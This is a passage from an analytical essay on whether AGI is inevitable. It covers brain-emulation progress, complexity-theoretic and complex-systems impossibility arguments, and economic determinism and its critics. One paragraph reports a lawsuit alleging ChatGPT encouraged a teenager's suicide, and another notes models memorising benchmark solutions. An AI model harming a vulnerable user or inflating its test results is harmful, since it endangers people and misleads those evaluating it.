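Computing is further ahead than the data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of activity took about ten hours. They had no wiring map, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation did not reproduce anyone's memories or skills. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed model of a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, which ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it and on the 2025 review, said that it "shows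 the door is open" to much larger models. That is fair as far as computers are concerned, but Zanichelli and colleagues, including Arkhipov, name the lack of data as a more fundamental limit than hardware.

Fruit flies are the best test of brain emulation so far, because the models use wiring mapped from a real fly's brain. In 2024 a group at Berkeley modeled all of a fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. When they fed the model signals for the taste of sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in living flies. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model's connections never change with experience, so it cannot form memories. A company's demonstration is weak evidence of how closely the model matches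 a fly, but the lack of memory alone disqualifies it as a model for AGI. A human emulation with the same defect could not follow a long conversation or learn a job.

Some projects described as digital brains do not attempt emulation. In November 2026 Stanford University announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. Such scans show activity in patches of tissue but cannot distinguish single neurons, so the result will be a simulation in the sense of the diary example, regardless of its value to medicine.

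The Asimov Press essay predicts a human emulation "in the next few decades". That is a guess by someone who works in the field, but it is well within the centuries that Chalmers allowed. Nobody has found a law of nature or an absurd cost that would prevent an emulation, but nobody has shown which details of the brain it can leave out. If the wiring and a few facts about each type of cell are enough, the remaining work is mostly expensive engineering. If an emulation also needs the state of individual molecules at every connection, it could take far longer than anyone now expects.

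The pace also depends on how many people want to do the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If a few funders lost interest, brain emulation could be delayed by decades, even with no law against it.

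## Two arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

Most companies that want to build AGI train programs on enormous numbers of examples of what people have written and done, rather than copying brains. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that nobody can create human-like intelligence this way in a realistic amount of time. They offer a mathematical proof and present it as a refutation of the claim that AGI is inevitable.

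*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) makes the broader claim that AGI is impossible by any method. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo.

Both arguments concern the second condition for inevitability, that people can find out how to build AGI with the resources available to them. Neither depends on unknown physics, as Penrose's argument does, or on a distinction between thinking and seeming to think, as Searle's does.

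### Intractable problems

A problem is intractable if the computation it needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that no real computer could finish. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, a method that needs n³ steps for a problem of size n will solve a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps will take about 40 trillion years. With the second method, a computer twice as fast could only handle a problem of size 101 in the same time.

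A machine might have to learn from examples how to answer yes-or-no questions that are each five bits long. There are 32 such questions, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to answer them all. With six-bit questions there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways, and with ten-bit questions the number has 309 digits. An ordinary English sentence takes hundreds of bits. Each example only halves the number of possibilities, so a learner that assumes nothing about the pattern has to see the answer to every question.

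A learner can do better by assuming that some short program produces the answers. Suppose the program is at most 1,000 bits long. A standard result in learning theory implies that any program within that limit that fits about 70,000 random examples will almost certainly be right at least 99% of the time on new questions. But there are far too many such programs to search through, so the learner can have enough data and still never find one that fits.

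Van Rooij and her colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly, but people have looked for a fast method for more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

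### The Ingenia theorem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour is also a string of bits. The set *B* contains all possible behaviours, and a smaller set *Bₛ* within it contains those that are human-like in situation *s*. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*, which describes the situations that arise and how people behave in them.

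Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*Bₛ*| ÷ |*B*| is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin can be tiny, such as 1/*n*², provided it doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer. With that margin, if the only behaviours are "yes" and "no" and situations are 100 bits long, the program has to be right 50.01% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably, because a similarly small probability of finding one counts as success.

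Van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier in other ways too. Her examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including one nobody has invented yet. The researchers also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They reason that if her problem is intractable even with these advantages, the problem facing real engineers must be at least as hard.

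They prove this using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to take random yes-or-no questions with their answers and determine whether an efficient program of limited length answers every question correctly, or whether no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

It sounds easy to tell perfection from chance. But the answers may look random even when a perfect program exists, much as an encrypted message looks like gibberish to anyone without the key. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. The argument then goes as follows:

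1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for her learning problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give her method the questions and answers as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on new questions, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best one will almost certainly beat a coin toss by a noticeable margin. If no program of that length can beat a coin toss, this one won't either.
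5. Ingenia's method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so she has no such method.

The proof appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The paper concludes from this result, which it calls the Ingenia theorem, that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human only until someone tests it properly. It applies the same conclusion to language, reasoning and perception separately. It argues that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building these abilities one at a time, because a fast way of building and combining the parts would be a fast way of building the whole.

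### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) notes that the proof would work just as well if the situations were photographs and the behaviours were labels. By the same reasoning, no program could learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is trivially easy, whereas labelling ImageNet might conceivably be intractable in some sense that engineers got round.

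According to Guerzhoy, the argument mistakenly gives *D* two meanings. When van Rooij and her colleagues describe Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, Ingenia's method also has to work on the questions and answers of Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. A method that could learn human behaviour might fail completely on those. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, but human behaviour is only one pattern, and it is highly structured. For example, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players mostly make legal moves.

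A problem can be intractable in general even if many cases of it are manageable. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. To show that AGI is out of reach, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

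According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij thinks it matters that the proof does not allow completely arbitrary patterns, since a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently. But this requirement excludes too little, because a computer can efficiently generate strings that no person would ever utter, or the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour does include the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that this repair works. The pattern may be much easier to learn if the examples include the person's working, and without the working, the task may be one that nobody should expect a machine to manage. For example, neither a machine nor a human onlooker could predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random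 key as long as the message.

Any repair would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for a learner's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. For example, the network that learned ImageNet in 2012 was built to detect the same small shapes everywhere in a picture, which helps it learn quickly from photographs but would not help with encrypted text.

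Children show how much such preferences matter. Van Rooij and her colleagues assume that thought is computation and let Ingenia use any learning method, including the one a child's brain uses. If no efficient method could learn human-like behaviour from examples, children couldn't learn it either. They can because evolution has given them brains suited to it. This shows that a good enough starting point exists, but not that engineers can find one.

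Van Rooij and colleagues' claim about existing AI is even harder to accept. They write that present systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard of being slightly more human-like than chance. But somebody hitting keys at random would almost never type a sensible hundred-character reply to a question. A language model that did so once in a thousand attempts would be far above chance, and current models do it most of the time.

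Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that no finite test can refute the theorem, because it describes what happens as situations grow longer without limit. That is true, but for the same reason the theorem does not show how well a machine can do in situations of the length that people meet.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible, and he agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. The theorem is a sound result about learning in general, though computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to produce but infeasible to learn. It is also a useful warning against assuming that AGI must come because a suitable program exists and there is plenty of data. Van Rooij and her colleagues are right that anyone who says the search for such a program is bound to succeed needs a reason to think it is feasible, but they have not shown that it is infeasible.

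### The complex-systems argument

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on a distinction between two sorts of system. People can capture the behaviour of what they call a logic system in explicit equations. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. The system also keeps changing, so no fixed set of variables describes it for long. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument in more steps, which come down to these:

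1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour.
3. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can build such a machine.

The expanded second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) has the same core argument. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the mathematical part in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

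They borrow the physicist Ole Peters's example of a process that isn't ergodic. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players should grow by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much as before, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, while a few very lucky players raise the expected wealth to about $13,000.

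Someone who knew only the crowd's average would therefore badly misjudge what would happen to her. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning makes a similar mistake. A developer trains a program on past examples and shows that it makes few errors on others like them. This guarantees good results on future cases only if they come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing new situations, they argue, so nobody can collect an adequate sample of it.

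Landgrebe and Smith are right about guarantees, but a method can work without one. Doctors who faced a new virus in 2020 had learned their medicine from other diseases, and much of it still applied. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system can do it. They need a reason why only a living system could, and the statistics of changing distributions don't provide one.

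A non-ergodic process can still be modelled. The arithmetic above, for example, describes the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

### What "mathematically impossible" means

Landgrebe and Smith say AGI is impossible in the same way as a general solution to the halting problem. Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that, unlike Turing, they have not proved their result. They show at most that nobody has a suitable mathematical method now, and infer that nobody ever will.

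Their own remarks support his reading. The book repeatedly says that "existing" or "known" mathematics cannot model the brain. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that success would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and adds that he and Landgrebe "are not holding our breath". The book rules out such a revolution partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but their pessimism does not prove that it is impossible. Rapaport also points out that the specialists whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems reject the idea that such systems are beyond understanding.

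Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument against Deutsch. To simulate a brain from the laws of physics, someone would need to know the starting state of all its particles and everything that affected them from outside. Nobody can measure that, and they say they have never denied that a computer could do the simulation if somebody supplied the information. They respond in the same way to a well-known theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right network.

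They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. This standard is too high, because a living person also follows only one course of events and cannot predict most of what happens to her. If the simulation responded to each event as she would, it would be as intelligent as she is.

### Emulation and other designs

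The weakest step in the argument is the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to match it. Rapaport compares this to saying that the only way to the Moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He says most AI researchers want to reproduce what human thinking achieves, by whatever process works. Human intelligence also varies from person to person, so a machine only has to come within the human range.

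Engineers often build things they cannot model exactly. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers as complex systems. By their own account, then, people can build a complex system without a complete mathematical model of it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that a machine of any design has to act in a world full of complex systems, including people, and so needs a model of that world. They argue that even an approximate model will fail, because its results will diverge exponentially from reality over time.

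Weather forecasting supports only part of this argument. Small errors in a forecast do grow quickly, and nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon three months from now. But if meteorologists leave the same program running for a simulated year, it still produces believable winters, storms and dry spells, even though they no longer match the real weather. Similarly, an imperfect model of a particular engineer would soon make different decisions from hers, but those decisions might be just as good.

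People also act on incomplete models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith say self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, a standard no human driver has met. Rapaport suggests judging the cars by how many serious accidents they have instead. He argues that a model must leave things out to be useful, because a creature that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. If he is right, Landgrebe and Smith have shown that machines will make mistakes, which does not prevent a machine from being as intelligent as a person.

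### What language models have done since

The book's claim about conversation is more testable. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastering language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They wrote in 2022 that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. They predicted that machines would keep failing to understand puns, or would answer a cry for help with a routine question.

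OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. By July 2023 Rapaport thought that it arguably gave replies that suited a whole conversation, though he denied that it understood them. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to chat by text for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, participants judged it to be the person 73% of the time.

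Five minutes is a short conversation, and passing for human is easier than being a good doctor or negotiator. Long conversations remain a weakness. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The book's example of the cry for help was therefore a reasonable worry. But its prediction about training data was wrong for most everyday conversation, because developers gathered enough text to produce fluent and usually relevant replies on almost any subject. The prediction can be defended only if a machine must never fail in any conversation, a standard that people don't meet either.

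In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that language models write software very effectively if people check the results carefully. They focus on the tests that developers use to show progress, such as SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix real faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When other researchers released a harder test, partly based on private code, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, compared with more than 70% on the older one.

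Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that some of this gap is due to harder problems. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of 138 problems it audited had serious flaws. But some of those flaws caused the test to reject correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are.

Landgrebe and Smith's more interesting prediction is that tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training. ARC Prize's games come close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra did well on them a month before the paper appeared. Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss this result. It doesn't refute them, but it is evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they have seen.

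They accept that faulty tests do not prove AGI impossible. They have also argued that no suitable training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill with which people handle objects and situations. A plumber, for example, relies on skills that nobody has fully written down. But a robot could record its own attempts at the same jobs and learn from its mistakes.

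### Obstacles to one method and to all of them

Even if somebody repaired the Ingenia theorem, it would apply only to programs that learn from samples of human behaviour, because Ingenia can use any method but has only those samples to work from. It would not cover whole brain emulation, which would start from measurements inside the brain. It also would not cover programs that learn from results, as chess programs do when they play against themselves, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that no human has written. Landgrebe and Smith's argument likewise applies best to one project, writing equations that predict what a brain will do.

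Anyone who argues that no method can produce AGI has to explain why the same argument does not rule out human beings. Evolution and childhood turn ordinary matter into general intelligence without anyone modelling anything. Someone who accepts this but still thinks AGI is impossible has to identify something in that process that engineers can never reproduce or replace. Penrose proposes undiscovered physics, while Van Rooij and her colleagues do not propose a candidate. Landgrebe and Smith point to complexity, but they say it is also found in steam engines, which engineers can build.

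An obstacle to one method can still greatly change a forecast. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is a steady 5%, with four percentage points from training on human examples and one from all other methods. If somebody proved that training on human examples could never work, the chance of AGI within ten years would fall from 40% to about 10%. The chance within a century would fall from over 99% to 63%, and the chance that it eventually arrives would not change.

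## The economic argument: "The future of AI is already written"

If one method of building AGI fails, people will try another if they expect to gain enough from it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that the gain is so large that someone is bound to succeed. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their essay is the fullest recent case for technological determinism about AI, the view that human choices do little to alter the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which eventually reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

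Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An invention appears soon after the things it depends on become available, and several people often make it independently.
2. Civilisations that have no contact with one another arrive at the same basic technologies.
3. So physics and economic incentives fix which technologies people develop, and in roughly what order.
4. Societies give up a useful technology only when they have a substitute that works about as well and costs about as much.
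5. Machines that replace human workers altogether have no such substitute.
6. So people will build them, and the only choice is whether to hasten their arrival or wait for others to build them.

Full automation requires more than AGI, because it includes physical work. A society could have AGI and still lack a robot that can clean a room. But machines could hardly do every job without the full range of human thinking, so if the argument is right that full automation is inevitable, AGI is inevitable too.

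Barnett and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and that people can work out how to build it, since they presume a machine could in principle do any task. Their argument is about the next two conditions for inevitability, which are that someone tries to build it and that nobody stops them permanently.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each first ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray went to the patent office with nearly identical designs for a telephone.

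Sociologists have been collecting such cases for more than a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 in a 1922 paper on whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, later argued that independent multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining.

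A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out everything that nobody invented. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, two men will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three or more in about 80, while about 368 apples will go untouched. Price found that these proportions fitted Merton's counts of double and triple discoveries fairly well. Simultaneous discoveries can therefore be common even when more than a third of the ideas within reach go unnoticed, at least for a time.

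In the magazine Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes charting more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. He accepts that inventions always grow out of earlier ones, but says that nobody can work out the next big technology from the chart. For example, people overlooked the idea of the hourglass for a very long time. He notes that Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and that people in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338.

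Gaps are probably shorter now that millions of people do research for a living. Barnett and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But the chips were available only because people had decided to buy them, and short gaps are easy to find when you start from things that were invented. Nobody can say when the gap for AGI begins, because nobody has a complete list of what AGI depends on.

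The record of simultaneous invention does show that most inventors are replaceable. How replaceable they are depends on how many others are working on the same thing. Suppose each team trying to build AGI has a 5% chance of succeeding in any given year, whatever the others do.

| Teams at work | Average wait if all carry on | If one stops | If all stop for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | Never | Never |
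| 2 | 10.3 years | 20 years | Never |
| 4 | 5.4 years | 7.0 years | Never |
| 20 | 1.56 years | 1.61 years | Never |

If one of twenty teams gives up, AGI is delayed by about 17 days. Four teams is closer to the number of companies at the frontier, and if one of four gives up, the delay is more than a year and a half. The true delay might be shorter, because researchers who left the team that gave up would probably join its rivals.

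If every team stopped for good and nobody replaced them, AGI would never arrive, however many teams there had been. Simultaneous invention supports an executive's claim that somebody else will build AGI if her company does not, but it doesn't show whether all the companies, or their governments, could stop together. Bell and Gray invented the telephone at about the same time, but nobody had asked them not to.

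### Civilisations that converge

When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and their ancestors had lived apart from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, dyed cotton, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, though some of the genes behind these eyes come from a common ancestor.

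In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025) goes through the essay claim by claim. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models meant to work for individual people. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. His best example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues count among the technologies that distant civilisations developed separately. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never built a cart, even though the Maya laid paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long.

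Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He may underrate the explanation, since a handcart is not much use on a mountain path. But even if the historians are right, the Mesoamericans had the wheel and went centuries without using it for transport, because their circumstances differed from those of Europeans. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects other surprising differences between premodern societies, concludes that there are more workable branches of technology than people tend to assume.

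Drago also mentions a geared device that the Greeks used to track the heavens in the second century BC. Nobody built anything similarly complex again until about the fourteenth century AD.

A determinist can reply that all these gaps closed eventually, but their length matters. People in the Near East were using iron tools widely by about 1000 BC, and the Aztecs still had none when Cortés landed 2,500 years later. If the Aztecs were following "roughly the same" course, then so would a world that went without AGI for 2,500 years. The evidence from civilisations suggests that societies with similar needs and materials tend to find similar solutions, but it can't show that AGI is inevitable within any period a living person would care about.

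### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a more careful version of determinism, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. On this view, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. Research priorities affect only the order in which these capabilities arrive. He reasons that even a neglected capability will come within reach by some indirect route, or become so easy through general progress that a tiny effort is enough.

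The cost of sequencing a human genome shows how this happens. The first one took an international project and billions of dollars, but about twenty years later a laboratory could do it for less than a thousand dollars. If the computing needed for AGI became cheaper in the same way, a government that wanted to prevent AGI would have to watch thousands of small firms instead of a handful of giant ones. This is a good reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI arriving to rise, or at least not to fall so fast that AGI is never built. It isn't conclusive, because the same progress could also make a ban easier to enforce.

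Bostrom presents the idea as a conjecture and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail assumes the point in dispute.

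The conjecture is also about capabilities, and people can often get the same capability in several ways. They wanted to fly, and they built aeroplanes rather than machines with flapping wings. If people want cures for diseases and cheap legal advice, a large collection of specialised programs might provide both without any of them being an AGI. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

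Bostrom claims much less than Barnett and colleagues do. His view allows that if human history were run again, the Industrial Revolution might never happen and inventions might arrive only slowly, whereas they hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever people choose now. Like Deutsch's claim that AGI is inevitable, Bostrom's is most plausible as a claim about what happens if progress continues, and it gives no date.

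### Competition

The conjecture does not explain why a society would adopt a technology that it would rather do without. Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed an explanation in 2015, when he was an academic political scientist. He called it "military–economic adaptationism". An old saying holds that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

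At first, many groups can ignore a new technology or use it as they like. Then one group uses it to gain an advantage in war or trade, and the others have to copy that group or lose land, customers and people to it. Eventually the technology is everywhere, whether or not it has made life better. Dafoe's example is farming. The typical person's health and welfare probably fell after people adopted farming, but it spread across most of the world because farmers could feed far more people from the same land than hunters could.

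This helps settle an old dispute. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force with its own direction. Later sociologists studied how people had designed particular things, such as the bicycle, and found arguments, dead ends and competing ideas of what they were for. They concluded that people decide how technology develops, and they treated "technological determinism" as a term of abuse. Dafoe thinks both groups were right, but at different scales. Designers choose the shape of a bicycle, while over centuries competition favours societies that use effective tools.

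Dafoe's mechanism supports the claim that nobody will stop AGI for good more strongly than any other idea behind the economic argument. But it better explains how a technology spreads than why anyone develops it in the first place. No country has yet lost a war because it lacked AGI. Until someone builds it, the pressure comes from the fear that a rival will build it first. That fear depends on what each side believes the other is doing, so two governments that could inspect each other's data centres would have less to fear.

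The mechanism also favours only technologies that benefit their adopters. An AGI that its owners could not control might give them no advantage, although they might not learn this until they had built it.

Competition also varies in strength across times and places. Gunpowder came from China, and people across Asia and Europe used it expertly, but by the 1700s Europeans were far ahead, even though rulers elsewhere also faced rivals. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, an article in economic history, argues that competition alone cannot explain this. It adds that armies learn by fighting, and that political incentives and military conditions determined how hard each region worked to improve the technology.

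Dafoe thinks people can still make a difference. He says that in a crisis much depends on the ideas and character of the people making the decisions, which is partly why he joined DeepMind. But he warns people against putting effort into changes that the rest of the system will offset.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting together. He concedes that humanity isn't well coordinated now, but thinks that it is improving, and that a civilisation which acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Whether coordination is improving is debatable, but his objection identifies the main gap in the economic argument, which gives no reason to think that the competitors cannot make and keep an agreement. Competition makes this difficult because each party would gain by breaking the agreement.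 Whether it is impossible depends on how easily the others would notice a breach and what they could do about it.

### Technologies without a substitute

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have sometimes rejected a technology. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because people had coal and gas, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute, so several countries built them. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage, so the single generation since it became feasible is too short to test their claim.

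They give three more examples of restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

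In all three cases, a government was trying to control who had an existing technology or what they did with it, so none of them shows people trying and failing to prevent a first invention. Once somebody had written an AGI program, stopping it from spreading might well be as hopeless as stopping encryption was, since a stolen copy would work as well as the original. Before then, a government would have only a few large, visible projects to watch.

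Drago argues against the rule about substitutes using the example of energy. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised wind and solar power while they were still too expensive, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and eventually wind and solar could compete on price. So whether a substitute exists depends partly on earlier choices. Drago is right, and the rule therefore can't be a strict constraint on societies, because they can decide to create a substitute first.

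It is less clear what the alternative to AGI would be. Barnett and colleagues give the example of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, still has to be present to use them, whereas a thousand robots that work by themselves could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues expect the same difference in almost every job, so they think machines that replace people will outcompete machines that only assist them.

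Drago proposes AI that helps people with their tasks, very capable programs for narrow fields, and models that learn one person's knowledge and values and act on that person's behalf. He argues that tools which assist people would improve quickly because they have many more potential customers than systems that replace whole departments. That may hold for some years, but an employer who wants no staff will still want a system that replaces them. And if the personal models became good enough to compete with an AGI, they would probably be AGIs themselves. Drago's plan would then mainly change who owns AGI, which matters a great deal but does not make AGI less likely.

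The lack of a substitute does give people a strong and lasting motive to build AGI, which makes the third condition, that someone able to build it tries, very likely to hold as long as the work is legal. To establish the fourth condition, Barnett and colleagues need to show from history that motives this strong always defeat prohibitions, and three failed attempts to control things that already existed are not enough to show that.

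### Whether anything could count against it

Drago also objects that the claim is unfalsifiable. If nobody develops a technology, a determinist can say that it offered no decisive advantage. If it arrives late, as the wheel did in Mexico, the determinist can say that it was bound to come eventually.

The complaint is fair when applied to the essay. For example, Barnett and colleagues judge how large an advantage human cloning offers after seeing that nobody has cloned a human being. But the claim could be tested by estimating, before the outcome was known, how large and how quick an advantage each of a range of technologies offered, and then checking whether societies gave up any that ranked near the top. Barnett and colleagues do not attempt this. They also rely on an untested forecast that any nation which declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

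### Rare events

Some critics of determinism argue that a few people and moments have enormous effects. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that American missiles were on their way, judged it false and did not report an attack. If one such decision can change everything after it, the critics say, then small differences will accumulate and histories that start out alike will diverge.

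*Human agency at stake*, a reply to one such critic, answers that accidents mostly affect when a technology catches on. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it suited an alphabet much better than thousands of characters, so it changed the world only after Europeans took it up. Cornelius Drebbel built a submarine in 1620, and almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat. Both technologies eventually spread. The writer accepts that automation is inevitable unless a catastrophe destroys civilisation, but thinks that who benefits from it is still undecided.

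When many people work independently on the same thing, accidents tend to cancel out, because if one person falls ill, another finishes. But so few organisations develop frontier AI that a boardroom quarrel or a court case could shift the arrival of AGI by years. Drago points out that Google did not have to publish its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that OpenAI began as a charity funded by donors who expected no return. Other people would probably have found similar methods eventually, but perhaps much later.

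A nuclear war like the one Petrov may have prevented, however, could end technological development. Bostrom's condition would then fail, along with everything that depends on it. So rare events can greatly change when AGI arrives. They also add some probability that it never does, mostly through disasters that nobody would choose as a way of avoiding it.

### "Accelerate the inevitable"

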